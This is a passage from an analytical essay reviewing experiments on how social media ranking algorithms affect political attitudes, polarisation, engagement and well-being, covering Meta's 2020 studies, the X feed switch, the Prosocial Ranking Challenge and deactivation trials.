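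Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The editor of *Science*, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, said the criticism did not warrant a correction, but that the journal cared about how people cited the paper with another election approaching. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. That December, the journal published a correction to the paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, 2024). Journals correct papers for many reasons, so this does not by itself vindicate the critics.

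The random assignment is still valid, because everyone in the experiment lived through the same election and the same emergency. But the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking, so it cannot show that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation or leaves their attitudes unchanged. The emergency measures also applied to both groups in the other two experiments, and may have removed some of the material most likely to polarise people before the researchers changed anything. The episode supports premise 5, that better recommenders are feasible, since Meta apparently reduced exposure to untrustworthy news within weeks when it chose to.

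### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's cooperation because the platform already let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers paid each person to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks between July and September 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed surveys both before and after this period.

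Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. Within each group, they compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed. The Meta studies did not test the effect of switching the ranking on.

These are the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position.

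| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
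| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects on engagement and all the political attitudes, but not on partisanship, affective polarisation or well-being. Switching it off had no effects that were significant at the usual threshold.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%) and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

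This is direct evidence for premise 2, that what people see affects what they believe, at least for opinions on current issues. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that partisanship did not change because political identity changes much more slowly than views on current issues.

The effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off seem to be asymmetric, although the reason is less certain. A difference in statistical significance alone would not show this, since the non-significant result might just be less precise. But the "off" comparison was the more precise one, because it included about 3,760 people. If switching the ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index would have moved by −0.12, which is outside the 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 implied by the published estimate and its p-value.

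### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranking changes whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also had 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones, although liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

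People who switched to the ranked feed then began to follow some of the accounts it promoted. They were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to follow any conservative account (11.7% against 8.0%), with the clearest increase for conservative activists. Their follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not increase. At the end of the study, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who tried the ranked feed and then turned it off would therefore still see posts from accounts it had introduced.

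Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who has never used the ranking sees 8 activist posts in every 100. Switching it on raises this to 12, partly through recommendations and partly through new accounts the person follows. A long-time user who switches the ranking off might still see 11, because they still follow such accounts. The "on" experiment then measures a difference of 4 posts and the "off" experiment a difference of 1, although the same ranking caused both.

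Most Facebook users in 2020 had used a ranked feed for years, so the chronological-feed experiment tested the effect of turning ranking off. If the same process operates on Facebook, that study could have found no effect even though ranking had influenced its participants long before. Nyhan and colleagues raised a similar possibility about their own results. For ethical reasons, they had reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warned that a reduction might not lower polarisation by as much as an increase would raise it.

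The explanation fits some of the Meta results better than others. In the like-minded experiment, the researchers demoted posts from people's friends, Pages and groups, so existing follows could not have kept exposure at its former level. Alternatively, people's opinions may last once formed, whatever appears in the feed afterwards. That would also produce the asymmetry on X, and the X experiment cannot separate it from the effect of new follows.

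New follows also cannot easily explain the whole shift in opinion. If all of it had come from the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account, each of them would have had to move by more than three standard deviations. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because some people who already followed a conservative account may have followed more. Still, the recommended posts probably caused much of the shift, and the follows help to explain why it might last.

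The two projects' results do not conflict on affective polarisation, which did not change on X when the ranking was switched on or when it was switched off. The projects also addressed somewhat different questions. The main outcomes in the like-minded experiment measured how closely people's views matched their own side's. If everyone moved slightly to the right, conservatives would match their side more closely and liberals less, so the average match might hardly change.

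Experiments that paid people to leave a platform entirely, which cuts off followed accounts as well as recommendations, offer weak support for the mechanism. Gauthier and colleagues find some support in them, citing a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook for a month reduced political polarisation. But Cunningham points out that the effect came largely from a question about whether people had seen news that helped them understand each party, which is closer to a measure of exposure than of polarisation. The study's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly. In the larger, six-week 2020 version, leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

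### The 1,206 people behind the result

The estimated effect of switching the ranking on is based on the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, 580 of whom switched. Data on whom they followed are available for only 556 of them. For the combined index of attitudes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the reported estimate or nearly double it.

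The chronological users had rejected X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues weighted participants so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one. Comparing chronological users with one another is still a fair test for that group, but a typical user who had never seen a ranked feed might respond differently.

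The sample was too small to compare parties reliably, but the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views changed little, so the shift looks more like reinforcement of existing leanings than conversion.

The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggested that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be more conservative on X, and that it could favour other views elsewhere (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking many times since. Allen and Tucker (2025) warn in *Platform-independent experiments on social media* that such changes may invalidate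 earlier findings. The same caution applies to Facebook's results from 2020.

Another "on" experiment, with new users of a different platform, would do more to settle the question than further analysis of these data. New users would have no history of ranked recommendations and would not have already chosen a chronological feed.

### Creators, friends and years of use

Even a perfect repetition would miss effects that spread from one person to another. In the Meta study, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook ranked, and those friends may have found what they shared in their ranked feeds. If a ranking makes people angrier and they pass the anger on to their friends, some of it will reach both groups in an experiment, and the difference between the groups will understate the effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions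 spread, also notes that changing a feed's algorithm alters how people interact.

Creators also had no reason to adapt to feeds that so few people were using. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how attention would shift if a whole platform switched to a chronological feed. Users' engagement would spread more evenly over the accounts they already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. Some prominent accounts would therefore lose part of their audience and have a reason to change what they post, but the model cannot show what they would post instead.

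Effects that build up over years are even harder to measure, since few people would accept an assigned feed for that long and the platform would keep changing. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) proposes combining larger-scale experiments with models of how effects spread. An experiment might change the feeds of whole communities at once, so that friends received the same treatment. The models would still need assumptions about longer periods, but researchers could check some of those assumptions against the experimental results.

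### When a change of opinion is a harm

The X experiment shows that a ranking can influence opinions, but premise 4 requires that the ranking leave people worse off. Someone who comes to think inflation matters more may have learned something, and would not be harmed merely because Republicans share that priority. The same would be true of a shift towards Democrats' priorities.

A stronger case for harm would need evidence about how the opinions changed. The ranked feed could have made people more critical of Zelensky by showing them false claims, which would have left them misinformed, or by showing them accurate reports they had previously missed, which may have helped them. The large drop in posts from news organisations is concerning, but the researchers measured attitudes rather than knowledge, so they cannot say which happened.

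Another objection is that, whichever way opinions move, a company that can shift the views of millions of people by changing a few weights has a power that most of them never agreed to give it, and its owner could use that power deliberately. The experiment makes this worry more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone at X intended the result. Researchers could test the part about consent by telling participants afterwards what they had been shown and how their views had changed, then asking whether they were content with the change.

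## Experiments that rank feeds by other aims

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared engagement-based ranking with a simpler feed or with a version that had one element removed. None tested a ranking designed to serve people better, so they provide little evidence on premise 5, that companies could build better recommenders at a cost they can bear. Other researchers have built such rankings and tested them on real users without the platforms' help.

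### Changing a feed inside the browser

Participants in these studies install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. When they open X or Facebook, the extension intercepts the platform's posts and sends the text to the researchers' server. There, a language model or a smaller classifier trained for the job scores each post for some quality, such as hostility. The server reorders the posts by score, and in some studies also removes or adds posts, before the extension displays them. The control group also installs the extension but sees posts in the original order after the same delay, so a slower feed cannot explain a difference between the groups.

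The method doesn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. And an extension can reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected, unless the researchers collect others to add.

### Ten days with less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used the method on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a list from earlier research of eight attitudes that threaten democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the researchers treated posts with four or more as polarising. Before they changed the feeds, such posts made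 up 10.6% of what participants saw.

All participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, one experiment moved polarising posts far down its treatment group's feeds, while a parallel experiment added such posts to its treatment group's feeds. The table shows each experiment's effects relative to its own control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
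|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these are statistically significant. The effects on anger and sadness were probably brief, because a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants reported no change in their experience of X, so few probably guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

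The Meta experiments found no effect on affective polarisation, and neither did the experiment that switched X's ranking on and off. Piccardi and colleagues' result probably differed because they chose posts by their content, whereas Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, most of which was not about politics.

Adding a polarising post may have had more effect than removing one. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been polarising. The first experiment cut exposure to these by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, and the second raised it by 23%, or roughly four. Adding four posts a day therefore cooled people's feelings about as much as removing 15 warmed them. This resembles the asymmetry on X, where switching the ranking on had more effect than switching it off. But the added posts all matched the participant's own politics,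 which may have strengthened their effect. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the cooling of 0.2 to 4.8 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their figures do not quite establish their conclusion that any effect would be small. With fewer polarising posts, people liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. A true fall of 16% in likes would matter a great deal to a company, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect it.

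### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and longer test. The team invited researchers to submit ranking methods, chose three with help from a panel of judges, and added two of its own based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. From September 2024 to February 2025, it tested all five against the platforms' normal rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit.

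| Method | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, respect, reasoning, shared interests or personal experience |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage, fearmongering and stereotyping |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with others that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value |
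| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The first three are versions of *bridging-based ranking*, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides both value, or that tend to ease hostility between them. Diverse Approval promotes the first kind. A language model rated each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings. A post rated 5 for one side and 1 for the other scores 1, while a post rated 3 for both scores 3, even though each post's ratings sum to 6. X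 uses the same idea in Community Notes, its system for adding users' corrections to posts.

The two Jigsaw methods judge the language of a post instead of predicting who will like it. Uprank Bridging averages six positive qualities. The other version subtracts half the average score for manipulative rhetoric, such as scapegoating, and half the average for toxicity:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulative rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

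Suppose a moving personal story blames the other party for everything, and scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 on each negative measure. A duller but civil post scores 0.4 for bridging and 0.1 on each negative measure. Uprank Bridging puts the story first, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the ranking also counts the negative scores, the civil post comes first, by 0.3 to 0.1.

### What the five rankings changed

The next table gives effects on affective polarisation and reported experience in standard deviations, and effects on use in minutes a day. The experience index covers useful information, meaningful contact, upsetting events and content that was "bad for the world". A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

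| Method | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
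| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation most, although Stray and colleagues had too few participants to show that any method beat another. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the better of the two because it increased people's general trust in others and did not detectably worsen their experience. "Add News" made their experience worse and did not improve their knowledge of the news, which was its original purpose. Choosing the best method after seeing five results tends to exaggerate its advantage, so a new trial would probably find a smaller effect.

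Across all five methods, the team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The result for well-being is fairly precise and rules out a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The result for news knowledge is less precise and does not rule out a fall of about 0.11 standard deviations.

Experience probably worsened because two of the methods added posts from accounts the users did not follow. But Diverse Approval also added such posts, without a similar effect. The team suggests that experience may also have worsened because political news can be unpleasant to read, and because the rankings never went through the rounds of user testing that a company would run.

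### How much confidence the results deserve

If the methods did nothing and the ten main outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The worsening of experience (p ≈ 0.002) would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not. The evidence that these rankings made social media less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile. Still, all five methods moved polarisation in the same direction, and the team had published its plan to combine them before the experiment began, which supports the polarisation result.

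The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 points on the 100-point scale. The rankings narrowed it by 1.5 points, which on its own was not significant at the 5% level. Roughly half of the change in the polarisation index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. The team compares its 1.5 points with the 2.1 found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.1 consisted entirely of greater warmth towards the other party, so the earlier effect was larger than the comparison suggests.

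Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so dropout probably did not create a false effect. But people who keep a researcher's software for months may be unusually patient, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The three methods that add posts also started about a month late, and even later on Facebook, where they ran for only eight days before the pre-election survey began.

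Jigsaw paid for part of the study, several of its staff are co-authors, and one of the two most successful methods uses its classifiers. The authors declared no competing interests. The published plan limits how much a sponsor's preferences could influence the analysis, and Add News did equally well without Jigsaw's classifiers. A replication without Jigsaw's funding would still be useful.

### The cost in engagement

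The changes in use amount to about 7% of participants' average desktop time on Facebook and 11% on each of the other two platforms. Stray and colleagues conclude that companies cannot assume they have already found the best available balance between profit and the good of society. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms, even though Stray and colleagues promise less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" in their paper's subtitle.

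The headline figures for time may describe two methods instead of five. The published results for all five methods together match those for the two Jigsaw methods alone to within a thousandth of a minute on every platform, although the five-method analysis has nearly 80% more observations. A simple average of the five separate results gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a fall of 0.12 on Reddit and a rise of 0.13 on X. These averages have the same direction as the headline figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

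Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had favoured infuriating posts so heavily that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. That would fit the audits, in which X users did not want the political posts its ranking chose for them. But it does not explain why Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with less divisive ones, reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

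A stronger sign of a trade-off comes from an experiment that hid hostile posts altogether. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from half of them. Text counted as toxic if at least three in ten human raters would be expected to find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

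Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index of viewing, reactions, posts and advert clicks. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. People saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, and spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit. A company that cleans up its feed may therefore send some users to competitors that have not.

As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, less engagement need not leave users worse off. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for reading more posts of the same kind. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, while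 swearing made no clear difference. Some people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a clean version, so a filter that treats hatred and profanity alike would remove some things people enjoy.

Hiding toxic posts may also harm users themselves. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people whose toxic posts the extension hid. Hiding the same share of random harmless posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed did not cause the rise. Loneliness rose too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users than by large accounts. The researchers suggest that people can learn even from hostile posts what those around them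 are arguing about.

This is one fairly small study, and its result was the opposite of what most people would expect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in well-being from the method that moved toxic posts down. Its estimate is precise enough to rule out harm as large as 0.15 standard deviations, though it measured well-being with a different questionnaire. The results may differ because people can still see a post that has been moved down if they keep scrolling. Until someone compares the two methods directly, moving posts down looks like the safer choice.

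### Ranking for accuracy

None of the five rankings in the Challenge made people better informed. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) tested a ranking explicitly aimed at accuracy. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the design. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

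The researchers assigned each person to one of five rankings: random order, total engagement, approval by the person's own political side (a personalised form of engagement-based ranking), approval by both sides (bridging), or expected improvement in the accuracy of the group's beliefs. Ranking by the person's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. The accuracy ranking improved factual judgements compared with both random and engagement-based order. The bridging ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together only in some cases. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, the researchers likewise report partial support for their hypotheses.

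People rated the personalised engagement feeds as more "insightful", even though those feeds had made them less accurate. This is a problem for any company that hopes to fix its ranking by asking users what they found worthwhile, as in the earlier example with the term v, because users can rate a post highly just because it feels informative. The experiment was some distance from real use, since people saw three posts in a survey rather than a full feed, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. Ranking for accuracy also requires estimating which posts will improve people's judgement, which is much harder for a political argument than for a forecast that can eventually be checked against events.

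### Letting users or editors set the target

Researchers chose the aims of all these rankings. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that lets users choose, by moving a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value, the user sets a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the products:

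score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ × sᵥ(i)

Here wᵥ is the user's weight on value v, and sᵥ(i) is the strength of that value in post i. If a user weights caring at 1 and power at −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4 points. A post that scores 5 for caring and 4 for power gets 3, so it ranks lower even though it expresses more caring.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first study, 141 X users compared their normal feed with one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time (chance was 50%). They recognised feeds ranked by protecting nature 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others (47%). In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62%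 if they had moved more.

These results show that a language model can turn stated values into a visibly different feed. The studies did not measure whether people would like the feed, keep using it or be better off with it. The fall from 73% to 62% also suggests that the more values people express, the harder it becomes for them to check that the system has done what they asked. This is a practical difficulty because most people care about more than one value.

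A news publisher can also set a target for the mix of topics its readers see. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It multiplies an article's predicted chance of a click by the target share of its category divided by the share the system currently gives that category, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a site wants 6% opinion pieces and its system currently gives them 3%, the method doubles each opinion piece's predicted chance before rescaling. Readers who like opinion pieces still see more of them than other readers do.

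Kruse and colleagues tested the method on records of more than 13 million past visits to the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Adjusting the system to match the mix of articles that editors had made available made it slightly better at predicting which articles people clicked, but adjusting it to give every category an equal share generally made it worse. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on which value the system pursues, and some targets may cause no loss.

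The test supports that conclusion only weakly. It used old clicks, so nobody saw the adjusted recommendations, and people could click only on articles that the site had already offered them. The method also moved each reader's recommendations only slightly towards the editors' mix, and a change that small will often do little harm. An older method got much closer to the editors' mix.

### Whether effects this small are worth pursuing

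A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that this is small, but compares it with the long rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year on the 100-point scale. By that measure, the rankings reversed two and a half years of the rise. Single treatments, such as conversations and advertisements, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points, but their effects fade, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely.

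The team also expects that the effect would be larger if a whole platform adopted one of its rankings, for three reasons. First, the experiment could not change feeds on phones. If half of a typical participant's use was on a phone, and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, the effect of changing feeds on all devices would be about 0.05 standard deviations.

The second reason is that people who become less polarised also share less polarising material with others. The toxic-content experiment supports a similar conclusion. When the extension hid toxic posts from people's feeds, their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not change what they wrote.

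The third reason, that journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to the new ranking, could matter most and is the least certain. They might become more constructive, as the team hopes, or they might just learn to write what the classifier scores highly. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it turned out to mostly detect long comments. If a platform had adopted it, creators would have had a reason to write longer comments without adding nuance. Any score for compassion or respect is also a proxy, and millions of people would have an incentive to find its weaknesses.

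Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times what an individual experiment measures. If the same were true here, the narrowing of 1.5 points would become 15 to 30 points. American affective polarisation rose by about 0.6 points a year, or 24 points in 40 years, so a platform-wide change could undo well over half of that rise, or all of it. But nobody has tested that multiplier, and if adoption magnifies the benefits, it may also magnify the drawbacks for users' experience.

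The size of the benefit also depends on whether affective polarisation matters in itself. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether it weakens support for democracy or leads to violence, and their rankings reduced it without changing support for violence. So far, people have a modest reason to want these rankings if they think mutual dislike is bad for a country, but little reason if they care mainly about violence.

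The money at stake may also be modest. In the Challenge, total time on the three platforms fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level, so a company that chose the best method for its own platform might lose very little. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer such rankings to users of the social network Bluesky. People will be able to use it on their own accounts for as long as they want, but they will be a self-selected group, and creators will have little reason to adapt unless a large share of their audience uses it.

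## Studies of well-being and unwanted use

Switching X's ranking on or off had no detectable effect on well-being, and neither did the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Other researchers have tested a more drastic change by paying people to leave a platform.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the largest of the early trials, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited about 2,900 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Without Facebook, people spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends, and they knew less about the news. Their self-reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

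Two of the same economists then led a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the Meta project that also tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used either platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the comparison covers the five weeks after that. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

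In the table, effects on mood are in standard deviations, and a positive number is an improvement.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Overall emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Depression | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Anxiety | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Time on that platform's app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
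| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | no clear change |

The statistical evidence for the overall Facebook effect is strong. The Instagram effect is not significant after correction for the number of outcomes in the wider study, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out. Both effects are small, enough to move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, about five times the effect of leaving Facebook.

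The effect may be larger than average for young women. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the averages.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and those who did may differ from people unwilling to give up Facebook for $25 a week. Participants also knew they had left Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have been more likely to report that they did.

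### Why these trials do not test the ranking

Deactivating an account removes friends' posts, comments, adverts and notifications along with the recommendations, so the trials cannot show which of these affected people's mood. An earlier study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 found that it worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at that time, as Allcott and colleagues note, so if the finding is right, a social network can make people feel worse without a ranked feed.

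The results do not put an upper limit on the harm from ranking either. A feed could lower someone's mood by 0.15 standard deviations, and contact with friends on the same platform could raise it by 0.09. Leaving would then improve their mood by only 0.06, while a better ranking could improve it by 0.15.

Participants who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. These apps included TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, so many participants probably exchanged one recommender for another.

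### Separating habit from self-control problems

People who spend hours on an app may enjoy it, use it from habit, or keep giving in to temptation. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment that separated habit from temptation. They call a product habit-forming if using it now increases later use, and they say people have a self-control problem if they plan to use it less in future but then don't.

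In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which the researchers counted as social media. To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks later it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, whereas without habit it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

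To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day. People who always do what they planned have no reason to set such limits, but 89% of the group did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate includes the effect of habit, because giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

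Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self predicts this kind of overuse. But the experiment does not show how much of it comes from recommendations, since people also procrastinate with products that have no algorithm. The 31% figure also predates the growth of short-video feeds and comes from volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting their limits. Weighting the sample to match the American population made the estimate larger.

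Overuse is also compatible with a large overall benefit. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Unwanted use of 48 minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours over that period, so each unwanted hour costs a user roughly 25 cents. For the whole United States, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These estimates take other people's use as given, and that assumption matters a great deal.

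Paying people to cut down improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Many people call this pattern addiction. In Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that for most heavy users the problem is habit, which calls for different remedies, such as removing whatever prompts them to pick up the phone. He relies on a survey of a nationally representative sample of adult Instagram users, published in *Scientific Reports*. About 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction by clinical criteria, but 18% felt at least somewhat addicted.

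The same study also tested the effect of calling social media use addictive. Some participants read a statement from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive social media use is addictive, then thought about their own use. Compared with people who had not read it, they felt less in control, blamed themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down. This is a reason to be careful with the word in public messages, although the study measured feelings after about two minutes of reading and did not test whether anyone later used Instagram more.

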